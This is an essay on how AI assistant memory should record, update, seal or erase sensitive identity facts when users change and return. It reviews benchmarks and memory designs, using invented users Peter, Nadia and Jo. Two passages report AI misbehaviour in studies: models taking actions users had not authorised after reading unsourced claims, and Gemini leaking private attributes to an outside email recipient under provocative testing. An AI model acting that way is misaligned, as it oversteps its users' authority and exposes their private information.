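OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT would remember sensitive information only if the user asked. Yet Dash and colleagues found that 7 percent of the memories contained data in the categories European law protects most strictly, including health and religious belief. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35 percent of participants. These figures are approximate, because a language model labelled the data and agreed with the human annotators only 74 percent of the time.

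A language model acting as judge rated 77 percent of the memories as directly stated or paraphrased from the conversations, 14 percent as logical inferences, and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported. One user had asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." A wrong guess about a band does little harm. But inferring "User is Catholic" from "find me Mass times" in the same way would record a return to religion that the user had not mentioned.

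Some people would rather the assistant kept no record of such things. For *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 146 American users about times they had told an assistant something and later wanted it to forget. The researchers sorted the 179 incidents users described into 15 categories. These include health, stigmatised or taboo activities, and ideological beliefs such as religion, so they would cover Nadia's drinking and Peter's faith. No category is named for gender identity, though Jo's testosterone would count as health information. Only people who had wanted something forgotten could take part, so the study shows what kinds of information people regret sharing but not how common the regret is.

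Many of these users had to share the information to get useful advice. Others shared more than they intended while distressed, short of sleep or drunk. In both cases, the information helped with one answer, but the users later did not want it kept. This is a good argument for leaving some identities out of memory, and it is stronger for people who go back. If the assistant never stored that Peter was an unbeliever, he has nothing to correct when he returns to his faith.

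Xu and colleagues also built a filter called FENCE. Users choose which categories to protect, and a classifier checks their messages. The assistant can use a protected conversation while it lasts, but nothing from it enters memory. Fifteen people tried FENCE alongside ordinary memory controls. With the ordinary controls, only three found the memory settings without help, and seven asked the assistant to forget. Twelve of the 15 rated FENCE higher for how well they understood what it would remember and why. The study was a single session with a prototype, so it doesn't show how people would use the filter over months.

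Filtering also has drawbacks. Of the four models the researchers tested as classifiers, the best at finding sensitive content caught 94 percent of it, but about a third of its flags were wrong. FENCE excludes whole conversations, and one participant pointed out that a long chat could hold months of unrelated material. Participants disagreed about what to protect, and one was relaxed about race and religion because a stranger could easily know them.

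Nadia wants her assistant to leave wine out of recipes, so she would be worse off if it remembered nothing. A designer can often meet that need by storing only the instruction, since "leave wine out of recipes" and "no Lenten recipes" both work without a record of the reason. An instruction may still hint at its reason, but it doesn't state who the user is. Names are harder to separate from identity, because an assistant cannot call someone Jonah without storing "Jonah". A reasonable default is to store names and practical instructions, and to store a statement about sobriety, gender or religion only when the user asks.

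### How well assistants notice a change

Where a record exists, the assistant has to notice when it is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios, which language models wrote and experts checked. In each one, a user later says something that makes an earlier statement untrue, without pointing this out. One user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers place the two conversations among 48 others, making a history of about 150,000 tokens.

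They then ask three kinds of question. In a state resolution question, they ask directly whether the old fact still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work. A premise resistance question includes the false premise that it does, as in a request for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". To pass, the assistant must reject the premise or show that it knows about the change. An implicit policy adaptation question is an ordinary request, such as one for a week's commuting plan, where the right answer depends on the change but the request doesn't mention it.

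The best existing model in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2 percent overall. In half the scenarios, the new information changes the old fact directly, as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities at a new flat in Portland. On these, Gemini answered 92 percent of the state resolution questions correctly but only 30 percent of the premise resistance questions. In the other half, the change follows indirectly, as with the broken leg, and its premise resistance score was 14 percent. So it often identified a fact as out of date but still accepted a question that assumed the fact was true. *STALE and CUP-Mem*, the researchers' results page, also lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 28.3 percent overall. The researchers' own prototype, CUPMem, scored 68 percent. It decides whether old records still hold when new information arrives, and later blocks questions that rely on retired records.

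Newer scores are higher. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.8 percent on the indirect scenarios with an added layer that checks which memories are still usable. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46 percent on those scenarios in the original test. However, *TRACE* recast each scenario as an AI agent rejoining a team after an absence, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3 percent on this version with a simple baseline in place of the added layer. Much of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the different model and task. In a smaller comparison using a Qwen model, CUPMem scored 80.6 percent and TRACE 58.9 percent.

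### When the question is the news

These gains may not help Peter, and some could make things worse for him. Suppose he never tells his assistant about his return, and its latest record is still that, as of February 2024, he no longer believed. Next February he asks, "What should I give up for Lent, as a Catholic?" This looks like a premise resistance question, because it assumes a state that has ended, according to the assistant's memory. An assistant that had learned to reject such questions might remind him that he left the Church.

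Rejection is always right in STALE because each scenario gives the old fact first, then the change, then the question, and STALE filters the other conversations so that none can update the fact again. The premise resistance question is also in the third person, as if from an evaluator who had missed the change, so it contains no new information about the user. But Peter's question comes from Peter, and it is the newest evidence the assistant has about his religion. CUPMem, which did best on premise resistance in the original test, might also be the most likely to block him.

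Chao and colleagues acknowledge that STALE covers only single changes, though real users may change repeatedly, so nobody in it leaves a religion and goes back. Religious affiliation is one of the 104 attributes from which they generated scenarios, alongside commuting and caffeine, and a developer who tuned an assistant to this test would be teaching it to handle Peter's faith in the same way as his bicycle.

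The assistant should challenge some assumptions. If a user with a broken leg asks for a cycling route to work, the assistant should mention the leg, because wanting to cycle doesn't make the user able to. But users are normally the best source on whether they are Catholic, so the assistant should answer Peter's question about Lent and record that he described himself as Catholic that day. It need not record a conversion. A dated record of what Peter said will be true even if he is like the "liminal" people in Lim and colleagues' survey.

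### What a hint is worth

Often the user makes no claim at all, and the assistant has only a hint, such as a request for Mass times. A worked example, with invented numbers, shows how much the assistant could learn from it. Suppose 60 percent of people who have returned to the Church give this hint, and so do 10 percent of those who have not, perhaps because they are driving a parent. If p is the share of users who have returned, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a user who gives the hint is one of them:

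chance of a return = 0.6p ÷ (0.6p + 0.1(1 − p))

Suppose 2 percent of 1,000 users who once left have returned. Of the 20 who returned, 12 ask for Mass times, as do 98 of the 980 who did not. Only 12 of the 110 people who ask have therefore returned, or about 11 percent. If only the base rate changes, so that half of the 1,000 have returned, 300 of them ask, along with 50 of the others, and the chance that someone who asks has returned rises to 300 in 350, or about 86 percent.

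A second hint with the same rates would raise the 11 percent to about 42 percent, but only if it were independent of the first, and hints often aren't. A Mass in Peter's calendar, directions to the church and a lunch booking nearby may all come from one outing with his mother, and a system that counted them separately would overestimate the probability.

An 86 percent chance that a user has returned is not enough to justify rewriting their recorded identity. Rewriting the records of all 350 people who gave the hint would make 50 of them false, while waiting would leave 300 outdated for a while. By numbers alone, rewriting does less harm only if a false record is less than six times as bad as an outdated one. Nobody has measured that ratio, but there are reasons to think a false record is much worse. A user who has returned will often have a reason to mention the subject and can correct an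 outdated record in one sentence, but a user who has not returned has no reason to suspect that the assistant has changed anything.

A false update can also hide the correct fact. Deng and Sinchaisri compared two errors a memory system can make when it receives new information. It can fail to connect an update with the old fact, which leaves both active, so the model may still use the right one. It can also connect the update with the wrong fact and silently retire something that was still true. When they introduced the second error at a rate of 5 percent, the system lost the current value for 6.1 percent of queries. At a rate of 20 percent, it lost the current value for 22.5 percent.

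The doubt attached to a guess tends to disappear once the assistant stores it. "User is Catholic" omits the 14 percent chance that it is wrong. The assistant might then offer Lenten recipes, Peter might politely accept one, and the system could count his acceptance as confirmation. Zhan and colleagues found that models given unadopted claims with no indication of the source took an action the user had not authorised in 50.3 percent of cases on average.

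Even with better data, a hint would be evidence of what someone did, whereas an identity record is about how they describe themselves. An assistant could be certain that Peter attends Mass every Sunday and still not know whether he calls himself a Catholic. A guess about Nadia or Jo could expose something they had chosen not to say, particularly if someone else sees the screen.

### When to update and when to ask

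For these reasons, the assistant should update the record as soon as a user explicitly states a change, leave it as it is when the user only hints at one, and ask only when the task depends on the answer.

An explicit claim is something the user says seriously, about themselves, in the present. "I'm Catholic again", "call me Joanna" and "I'm drinking again" all qualify. The assistant shouldn't ask for proof or wait for the user to repeat the claim, but it should update only what the claim covers. "Call me Joanna" changes the name but not the pronoun, because Jo hasn't mentioned it.

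A hint can still shape the current conversation. If Peter asks for Mass times, the assistant gives them to him without asking whether he has gone back to the Church. It doesn't need to know why he wants them, and asking would be intrusive when the request is so simple.

When the assistant does need to know, it should ask the narrowest question that will settle the task. If Jo, who has just changed her name back, wants a short biography in the third person, the assistant can ask which pronoun to use without asking whether she has detransitioned. If Nadia asks whether she can take a sleeping pill tonight, the assistant should ask whether she has had any alcohol today, even if she is recorded as sober, because alcohol can be dangerous with sedatives. Her answer settles that night's question but does not by itself change the record.

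Under this rule, the assistant will miss people who go back without saying so. Nadia may be too ashamed to mention her drinking, and Peter might drift back so gradually that he never has a particular day to mention it. Their records will stay out of date longer than if the assistant acted on hints. The assistant can reduce the harm by responding to what they ask for now, as it does with the Mass times.

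An assistant following this rule would also lose marks on STALE wherever the correct answer requires inferring a change of religion from a hint. Inference is sensible for most of what the benchmark covers, such as addresses, injuries and commutes, and the rule need not apply there. A designer would have to mark identity records as a separate class with a stricter standard of evidence.

### Difficult cases

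The rule is easy to apply to quotations if the assistant keeps track of who is speaking. Nadia might paste in a message from her sister that reads "Nadia's drinking again" and ask for help with a reply. Those are her sister's words, so the assistant doesn't change what it has stored. If Nadia adds "she's right", she is making the claim herself.

Fiction is harder because it can take exactly the form of an explicit claim. While living as Jonah, Jo might have drafted a story that began "My name is Joanna". The rule covers only what users say about themselves, so the assistant has to recognise that a narrator is speaking. A participant in the FENCE study pointed out that the filter might correctly detect a character's traumatic history and keep it out of memory, even though the writer wanted the assistant to remember it for later chapters. Such details are best kept in a record about the story,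 where the assistant can use them without attributing them to the user.

An assistant will sometimes guess wrong about jokes. "Two hours of guilt over a biscuit, I'm obviously still Catholic" is probably not a statement of faith. When the assistant cannot tell whether a claim is serious, it should treat the claim as a hint, since a sincere user can easily repeat it.

Shared accounts can defeat the rule. If Peter's mother borrows his tablet and asks what she should give up for Lent "as a Catholic", the assistant sees an explicit first-person claim on Peter's account and updates his record. Technical fixes for confusing one person with another are still weak. Deng and Sinchaisri's method for separating people who share a first name reduced mix-ups in their own test data but could not distinguish speakers with identical names in a public collection of conversations. Two people typing into one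 account may be even harder to tell apart. The assistant can watch for signs such as "my son Peter" and show a brief notice whenever it updates an identity record, so that Peter can spot the mistake. The record's date and wording would then help him work out where it came from.

If Nadia mentions her drink at the work dinner, she has made an explicit claim, but only about one evening. At most, the assistant should record that she said she had a drink on that date. It should not replace "stopped drinking on 12 May 2024" with "drinks". Chao and colleagues used a much stricter standard when they screened the background conversations for STALE. Under their instructions, "I ate a steak today" contradicts "User is vegetarian". That is a sensible precaution when building a test, because any doubtful conversation can be discarded, but a memory that worked this way would record every lapse as a relapse.

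The drink does matter if Nadia later asks how many days she has been sober. Some people would start again from the day after the dinner, and others would keep the original date and count the drink as one bad evening, so the assistant should ask her which date to count from.

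## What different memory designs do when a user goes back

How well Peter's assistant can respond when he tells it he is Catholic again depends on what it did with his old records when he left the Church. Memory systems handle that departure very differently, and running the same history through five designs makes the differences easier to see.

In January 2023 Peter told his assistant that he was Catholic and ate no meat on any Friday of the year, a stricter practice than many Catholics follow. On 14 February 2024 he said that he no longer believed and had started eating meat on Fridays. On 10 May 2026 he says, "I've been Catholic again since Easter." His history has the pattern A, B, A, where A is being Catholic and B is not believing.

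### The five designs

The simplest design keeps every record in use and leaves the language model to work out which one applies. Another design overwrites the old record with the new one. Zep's *Facts* explains that the company's memory service keeps an old record but closes it with an end date. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that moves contradicted records into an archive that ordinary searches don't reach. The prototype in Qin and Lu's *Memory of Memory* (2026) keeps old records in a graph that shows which record replaced which.

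| Design | After "I'm Catholic" (2023) | After "I no longer believe" (2024) | After "I'm Catholic again" (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything in use | Catholic | Catholic; unbeliever | Catholic; unbeliever; Catholic |
| Overwrite | Catholic | Unbeliever | Catholic |
| Dated records (Zep) | Catholic, from 2023 | Catholic, 2023–24; unbeliever, from 2024 | Catholic, 2023–24; unbeliever, 2024–26; Catholic, from 2026 |
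| Archive (TEPA) | In use: Catholic | In use: unbeliever. Archived: Catholic | In use: Catholic. Archived: unbeliever |
| Graph (Memory of Memory) | Catholic | Unbeliever, which replaced Catholic | Catholic, which replaced unbeliever, which replaced Catholic |

These entries follow from each design's rules if the system understood Peter correctly. The archive row holds only if he also repeated himself, because TEPA does not act on a single statement.

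By May 2026, all five designs have a record that Peter is Catholic. They differ in whether his past unbelief can still affect an answer and whether they still have anything from 2023, including what he said about Fridays.

### Keeping every record in use

A system that keeps every record may not mark which one is current. If Peter asks for ideas for Lent, the system searches for records that resemble his question, and "asked for no more Lenten recipes" is a closer match than "Catholic again since Easter". *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of personal assistants, describes a similar failure with a user whose diet changed. When her request shared words with an old record, such as "spicy Sichuan", searching the raw records could mislead the assistant. A memory that condensed the records into a summary did better across her 20 tasks.

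To measure how quickly the problem grows, Qin and Lu gave a language model text updates about household objects being moved, then asked where each object was now. With a search over all the updates, the model was right every time after one move, 72.9 percent of the time after two, and 25 percent after eight. The search nearly always found the right updates, but the model could not put them in order. Numbering the updates in order of arrival raised the score to 97.9 percent after two moves and 64.3 percent after eight. A memory that worked out each object's current location as updates arrived scored 100 percent regardless of the number of moves.

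Peter has also changed twice, but the comparison isn't exact because every move in this test took the object somewhere new. Peter's oldest record is right again, so a model that mistakenly uses it instead of the latest one may still give the right answer by luck.

According to Zhou and colleagues, if an outdated record reaches the model in a share ξ of cases and the model follows it in a share η of those, keeping the record in use adds at least ξ × η to the error rate. With invented numbers, if the record of Peter's unbelief reached the model for 40 percent of his questions about religion and the model followed it half the time, the record would make 20 percent of the answers wrong.

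### What overwriting loses

Overwriting handles the return itself well. One sentence from Peter puts "Catholic" back in his profile, and the profile holds no record of his unbelief that could surface when he asks about Lent. Overwriting is also accurate when a system is told each new fact explicitly. On one such test from MemoryAgentBench, a public benchmark, Zhou and colleagues found that overwriting and TEPA both scored 0.890, against 0.583 for keeping everything in use.

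Overwriting loses the details attached to the earlier identity. Peter's habit of avoiding meat every Friday disappeared from memory when he said he had given it up, and the assistant cannot infer it from "Catholic", since many Catholics don't keep it. If he has taken it up again, he only has to say so in one more sentence.

Nadia could lose more if, over two years, she and the assistant had worked out a plan for parties in which she drove herself, kept a soft drink in her hand and left by ten. When she reported drinking most evenings, an overwriting system would replace her sobriety record and drop the plan as out of date. If she stopped again in January 2027 and told the assistant "I've stopped drinking", it would restore her status but not the plan. She would have to rebuild it during the first weeks of sobriety, when she needs it most.

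Overwriting also erases the difference between a preference that has changed and one that the user has only withdrawn, as Lu, Guo and colleagues point out in *HabitusMem* (2026). Their system labels each record active, superseded or retracted. A retracted record is one that the user has asked the assistant to stop using, which doesn't make it false. Jo made this kind of request in 2024, when she asked the assistant to stop calling her Joanna but never claimed that Joanna had not been her name. A system that replaces "Joanna" with "Jonah" cannot record that she only withdrew the earlier name.

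### How a summary can rebuild an old identity

Overwriting a stored record does not change the chats it came from. A system that builds its memory from past chats in the background, as ChatGPT does, can therefore recreate an identity that the user has already corrected.

Suppose 40 of Peter's chats from 2024 to 2026 mention that he isn't religious, and two mention his return to faith. A summary weighted by how often each subject came up would describe him as an unbeliever. If the system then replaced his profile with that summary, it would undo his correction without any new statement from him.

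A limit on how much text the system reads can have the same effect. HabitusMem rewrites its memory from the raw chat log whenever the history or the user's request changes, and a fixed rule selects the part of the log that fits within the limit. In one of the two benchmarks Lu and colleagues used, the rule kept the beginning of each history, and in the other it kept the beginning and the most recent chats. If the system kept only the beginning of Peter's log and that part ended in 2025, the memory would describe him as an unbeliever, no matter how clearly he had announced his return in 2026.

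The same process could have put "Joanna" back into Jo's profile while she was living as Jonah. Summaries are still useful, as the VitaBench example suggests, so a designer can keep them and constrain them. The designer can give the summariser the current identity records with their dates, and check each new summary against those records before the assistant uses it.

### Closing a record with a date

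Zep attaches four dates to each record. Two describe when the fact was true, and two describe when the system recorded it and when it marked it as no longer valid. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, calls the first timeline valid time and the second transaction time. According to Graphiti's *temporal model*, which documents the open-source library Zep developed, an old fact stops being true on the date its replacement starts. Peter's records would look like this:

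| Record | True from | True until | Recorded | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter is Catholic | 8 January 2023 | 14 February 2024 | 8 January 2023 | 14 February 2024 |
| Peter does not believe | 14 February 2024 | 5 April 2026 | 14 February 2024 | 10 May 2026 |
| Peter is Catholic | 5 April 2026 | – | 10 May 2026 | – |

The second row shows that Peter's profile was out of date for five weeks, from Easter until he mentioned his return. The dates also let the assistant answer questions about the past, such as why he had no plans for Easter 2025. A dated record can still be false, according to Zep's documentation. If Peter's mother had been typing on his tablet, the system would have dated her statement the same way.

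Graphiti also rewrites the text of a closed record. In an example from Zep's *Beyond Static Graphs*, Maria, a junior manager, is promoted, and the system rewords the record of her old job to show that she "used to" have it and that the promotion ended it. Peter's record might become "Peter used to be Catholic, until he stopped believing." That sentence is still true after his return, but it would mislead a model that saw it without the newer record.

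The rewriting can also introduce a reason the user never gave. When Jo says only "call me Joanna again", a model closing the old record might get the dates right but invent an explanation, writing that she "used to be Jonah, until she accepted that she was a woman".

Developers can remove an end date by hand, according to Zep's *Clearing edge timestamps and replacing attributes*. Reopening Peter's 2023 record this way when he returns would be a mistake, because the data would then show him as Catholic without a break since 2023, much as Pew's survey on religious switching counts him as a lifelong Catholic. A new record with a new start date keeps the gap.

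### TEPA's archive

In TEPA, each record has a key, which identifies what the record is about, and a value. For Peter the key might be "religion" and the value "Catholic". The system counts how many later observations support the value (s) and how many conflict with it (f), and estimates how likely the record is to be valid:

estimate = (s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2)

A new value becomes a candidate after three supporting observations, and the system starts using it if its estimate is at least 0.6. The system archives a record in use if its estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if it has at least three outcomes and fewer than 34 percent of the recent ones support it.

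Suppose Peter had mentioned being Catholic three times by 2024, which gives an estimate of 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. If "recent" means the last three observations, his first statement of unbelief changes nothing, because two of the three still support "Catholic". After his second, only one in three does, which is just under the limit, so the memory archives "Catholic". It then holds no religion for him until his third statement makes "unbeliever" the current value. Without the rule about recent observations, he would have to contradict the old record nine times.

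These thresholds suit a system that has to infer a change from noisy evidence, such as whether a software tool worked. They would be a poor fit for identity, because a user who says "call me Joanna" should not have to say it three times.

#### The four phases

Zhou and colleagues tested TEPA on simulated tasks in which an agent had to choose the right tool. Each run had four phases of 40 tasks. The first was stable, the second brought light changes, the third reversed which tool worked, and the fourth was a return. Nobody told the agent when a phase began. The researchers repeated the test 50 times and reported these success rates for the reversal phase:

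| Memory | Success rate during the reversal |
|---|---|
| Keep everything in use | 0.210 |
| Overwrite | 0.210 |
| No memory | 0.309 |
| TEPA | 0.950 |

Keeping outdated records in use was therefore worse than having no memory. TEPA failed about two tasks in 40, mostly just after the reversal, while it was still collecting evidence against the old record.

Overwriting got its score in this test because the system replaced a record only after the agent had succeeded with a different tool. The system kept recommending the old tool, so the agent kept failing and never had a new success to record. Peter's assistant doesn't have this problem, because he states the new value himself. The MemoryAgentBench result, where overwriting equalled TEPA, is a better guide to his case.

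The return phase is the closest match to a user who goes back, but Zhou and colleagues show its results only in charts and give no success rates in the text. The averages allow a rough inference. TEPA beat keeping everything by 0.740 during the reversal but by only 0.167 on average over all four phases. Since the phases were equally long, the differences in the other three must add up to 4 × 0.167 − 0.740, or −0.072. Keeping everything was therefore slightly better in those three phases, by about 0.024 per phase on average.

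It is unclear how much of that difference arose in the return phase. A system that never stopped using the original record would probably have an advantage there, because it has the record ready when it becomes correct again, whereas TEPA has to gather evidence first. Zhou and colleagues describe the archive as allowing "re-promotion", but also write that fresh evidence can promote a new record under the same key. Which of these happens would matter for Nadia, because her party plan would come back only if the system reinstated the old record or followed a link to it.

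#### Tidy categories

These results come from a simulation in which a fixed program chose the tools, so no language model could misread a record, and every observation arrived with a clean key. When the researchers corrupted 20 percent of the keys, TEPA's success during the reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.777. In ordinary conversation, a model has to assign the keys, and it might file "I went to confession yesterday" under religion, weekly habits, or nothing at all.

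A separate test used changing user preferences, which are closer to Peter's case. During the reversal, a version of TEPA that tries out each new record before relying on it scored 0.872, compared with 0.837 for no memory and 0.138 for keeping everything. The archive prevented the harm that old preferences cause, but over the whole test the difference between this version and no memory was not statistically significant.

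### Memory of Memory's operations

Qin and Lu's system also keeps one current value for each key, but it records how each value relates to the one before. A language model reads each new statement and chooses one of six operations:

| Operation | When it applies | Current value afterwards | What happens to the other value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCEPT | A newer value replaces the current one | The new value | The old one becomes "superseded" |
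| REJECT | The current value was wrong | The new value, or the previous one if the user gives no new value | The wrong one becomes "contradicted" |
| REVOKE | Someone retracts the current value | The previous value, if there is one | The retracted one becomes "revoked" |
| CONTEST | Two values conflict and nothing shows which is right | The existing value, marked as disputed | The new one stays as an alternative |
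| RESOLVE | Later evidence settles a dispute | The value that the evidence supports | The others become "contradicted" |
| NOOP | The statement changes nothing | The same value | No change, though the statement may count as support |

Qin and Lu illustrate the value of these links with a client's budget. The memory holds a figure of $30,000, then records an increase to $50,000. A week later the user says the $50,000 was an error. Because the graph records that $50,000 replaced $30,000, the system can restore the earlier figure without the user repeating it. If the user retracts several values in a row, the system steps back through them one at a time.

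In each of 140 simulated test cases, the memory stored an object's location, received a false update giving another location, and later received a message that the update had been wrong. The message didn't mention the original location. The system recovered the original in every case where it had accepted the false update. With old records switched off, so that each update overwrote the last, it never recovered the original. Graphiti kept the original location in every case but never recovered it either, because it had no operation for reopening a closed record.

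The gap between 100 percent and 0 percent is a real difference in ability, but it follows from the design of the test. An overwriting system cannot restore a value it has deleted unless someone repeats it. "I'm Catholic again" repeats the value, so an overwriting system would pass in Peter's case. It would fail if Jo said, "Stop calling me Jonah and go back to my old name." The assistant would have to ask for her old name, even though it had used that name for years.

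Ordinary conversation is also harder than the simulation. On 78 questions about facts that had changed over long chat histories, answering from the graph's current values was right 52.6 percent of the time, while searching the conversations directly was right 69.2 percent of the time. The small model that wrote the records missed changes that users mentioned in passing, and a larger one raised the score only to 61.5 percent. The system also stored the same attribute under different names, so a new value often failed to replace the old one. For example, it could store Peter's "religion" and "faith" as separate entries, with only one of them listing him as Catholic.

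### Rollback and superseding

Memory of Memory could restore "Catholic" to Peter's profile in two ways. He would get the same recipes either way, but the data would imply different things about the two years in between.

If the system supersedes the record of his unbelief, it marks that record as true then but not now and adds a new Catholic record that starts in 2026, which shows that he left the Church and came back. If it rolls back, it marks the unbelief as an error and reopens the Catholic record from 2023, as if he had never really left.

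A programmer might prefer rollback simply because it restores the old record with everything linked to it. But rollback also records as fact, without Peter's input, that his unbelief was never real. His mother may agree, thinking he was always a Catholic underneath, while a friend from those years may think he was at his most honest then.

The choice is more sensitive for Jo. Rolling back "Jonah" would record her two years as a man as a mistake, which some relatives may have called them all along. She may see those years as a mistake, as right for her at the time, or as something that family pressure ended, and she could say "Call me Joanna" in any of these cases.

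Rolling back Nadia's record would make it false, because she did stop drinking in May 2024 and stayed sober for more than two years. Treating her sobriety as an error because she drinks now would erase that achievement and build the all-or-nothing view of relapse into her data.

#### Updating and revising

Katsuno and Mendelzon's *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) draws the same distinction. Superseding is what the paper calls an update, which brings stored information into line with a world that has changed, as when Joe's salary rises by 5 percent. Rollback is a revision, which takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same, as when someone discovers that the payroll office had typed Joe's salary wrongly.

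Many changes involve some of each. Boutilier (1995), in *Generalized Update*, imagines a warehouse controller who believes it is snowing on a route and expects the trucks to be late. One arrives on time, so either it got through the snow quickly or it never snowed. News about the present may therefore also correct a belief about the past. Peter's return is ambiguous in the same way, since he may have regained his faith or concluded that he never lost it.

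Boutilier's model resolves such cases with the most plausible explanation. That is reasonable for trucks, where the controller needs a forecast and can check the weather. An assistant that did the same with Peter would be using what usually happens to other people to decide which of his selves was genuine.

A system can also go wrong before it reaches this choice. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates true updates, which should replace an earlier state, from false contradictions, which should leave a stable fact alone. The distinction is sensible for testing a memory, but someone has to decide which facts are stable. If a designer counts religion and gender as stable, the assistant will treat "I'm Catholic again" as a false contradiction and keep the old record, which has the same effect as a finality policy.

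Restoring an identity also doesn't settle what else should come back with it. Logicians have debated a principle called recovery, which holds that if you remove a belief and then put it back, you regain everything you believed before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives a counterexample. A reader sees in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out the book is a novel and drops both beliefs. If a reliable source later says that Cleopatra had a child, that gives the reader no reason to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter. Likewise, Peter's return doesn't show that he has given up meat on Fridays again, even if the old record is still available.

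### Letting the user's words decide

Only the user can say whether an earlier identity was a mistake or a part of their life that has ended. The choice of memory operation should therefore depend on what the user said, but usually the user won't have said which it was.

| What the user says | What the memory should do |
|---|---|
| "Call me Joanna again." | Close the request for "Jonah" with a date and no reason |
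| "I've changed. I believe again." | Supersede the record of unbelief |
| "I was mistaken. I never really stopped believing." | Roll back, and store his words and the date as the reason |
| "I never told you I'd left the Church. That was my mother, on my tablet." | Roll back as a recording error |

The first row is the default, but what it implies depends on how the assistant worded the original record. Superseding "Jo is a man" would imply that she was a man until 2026, which is also a judgment, and one she might reject. Closing "on 3 March 2024 the user asked to be called Jonah" implies only that the request no longer applies. The assistant doesn't need to ask her which interpretation is right, because it can use the name she wants without knowing.

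Peter's "I was mistaken" justifies rolling back his current status, but it doesn't change what he said in 2024, so the assistant should keep that dated statement as it was and store the newer one beside it. The last row is different because the earlier statement came from his mother, not from him. Qin and Lu designed rollback to undo false entries like this one, and the assistant should either attribute the statement to her or remove it.

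People can also change their minds about whether they were mistaken. Jo might say in a bad week that Jonah was a mistake, then retransition a year later and see it differently. Her new account can supersede the old one if the memory records that she said this on a certain day, but if it holds only the label "contradicted", her second request for the name Jonah will look like a return to a known error.

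A designer cannot assume that a language model will choose the right operation. ACCEPT was correct for nearly all the changes in Qin and Lu's natural test data, and they tested retractions and conflicts only in controlled simulations, so there is little evidence that a model can distinguish "I've changed" from "I was mistaken" in ordinary conversation. A simple safeguard is to block REJECT and REVOKE for identity records unless the user says in a message that the earlier record was wrong. The system could store that message with the operation so that anyone checking the record later can see the reason for it.

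When a user goes back only partly, memory also needs to record where each fact applies. Jo might go back to Joanna with her family in June but remain Jonah at work until she has told her colleagues. Memory of Memory allows only one current value per key, so a single entry for "name" could hold only one of these. Lu and colleagues give each record a scope, meaning the situations in which it applies. The assistant could then write to her aunt as Joanna and sign her work emails as Jonah until she asks it to change those too.

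## Whether to erase, seal or keep the old record

Suppose Jo's assistant already knew her as Joanna when she took the name Jonah in 2024. The designer could have the system erase "Joanna", leaving no copy, keep it as history that the assistant may draw on in any chat, or seal it, which means storing the name but not using or mentioning it unless Jo asks. The designer faces the same choice in 2026, when Jo goes back to Joanna and "Jonah" becomes the old name.

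### The harm old records can do

Much of the evidence that old records hurt people comes from social media. In *Digital Footprints and Changing Networks During Online Identity Transitions*, Haimson, Brubaker and colleagues analysed written answers from 283 transgender people who had transitioned while using Facebook. Old photographs, names and gender markers kept resurfacing. One woman had opened a second profile to separate her old life from her new one, but Facebook's face recognition then suggested her former name as a tag on pictures of her. People posted old photographs of another woman with captions about what she "really" looked like. A man had six years of pictures to untag one at a time and expected this to bring back painful memories.

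The survey asked mainly about difficulties, so it can't show how common they are. The researchers found signs that 124 of the 283 people (44 percent) wanted to forget their past or were actively managing its traces. Another 72 (25 percent) did not feel this way, and the other answers were unclear.

Who sees the old identity matters too. In *Disclosure, Stress, and Support During Gender Transition on Facebook*, Haimson, Brubaker and colleagues analyzed data from 242 people in the same survey. They linked managing disclosure to higher stress, and support from Facebook friends to lower stress. A chat with an assistant is usually private, which removes some of this risk, but assistants also write to other people. *ForgetMeNot* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited five commercial assistants using invented users with 83 personal attributes. In one test, Gemini sent emails that together revealed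 59 of the 83 to an outside recipient, including that the user had come out as gay and lost contact with family. The researchers were trying to provoke leaks, so ordinary emails would presumably reveal less.

An old record can hurt even when nobody else sees it. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you*, a reporter asked ChatGPT for a portrait based on what it remembered about her. The portrait showed her with a wedding ring, although she was no longer married. She compared this to "inadvertent algorithmic cruelty", a phrase the blogger Eric Meyer coined after an automatic Facebook video showed him pictures of his daughter, who had recently died. ChatGPT may have remembered the marriage, or the image generator may have added a ring by chance, and she could not tell which from the picture alone. Few designers would class a marriage as sensitive, so a filter for health, religion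 and gender would not have spared her.

The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around 200 CE, counts reminding a penitent of his former deeds among the wrongs that people do with words (Bava Metzia 4:10). The Hebrew term for a penitent literally means "master of return", so the rule protects people who go back as well as people who leave. Peter's assistant would break this rule if it answered a question about Lent by bringing up his two years of unbelief. But the rule only forbids such reminders and does not require anyone to forget what happened.

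Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that forgetting matters in itself. Two friends both forget most of what they have said to each other, which makes it easier for them to forgive and to change. An AI system can store and retrieve everything a user tells it, while the user remembers only some of it. The argument is theoretical, with no measurements, but it explains why a user might want a record gone even if the assistant never mentions it. Jo might speak less freely if she knows the assistant still has "Joanna" on file.

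#### Records in the wrong conversation

A kept record can also affect answers that have nothing to do with it. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 language models a short list of facts about an invented user, then a question to which some of those facts were irrelevant. Irrelevant facts intruded on the median model's answers in 53 percent of the 200 cases. The rate ranged from 4 percent for GPT-5.2 to 91 percent for a Qwen model. When the researchers shuffled the lists between cases, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their previous level, so the particular facts on each list caused most of the failures.

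These rates are higher than a user would see in ordinary chats, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail and counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers was bad. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the rates range from 4 to 91 percent, so the harm of keeping a record depends heavily on the model.

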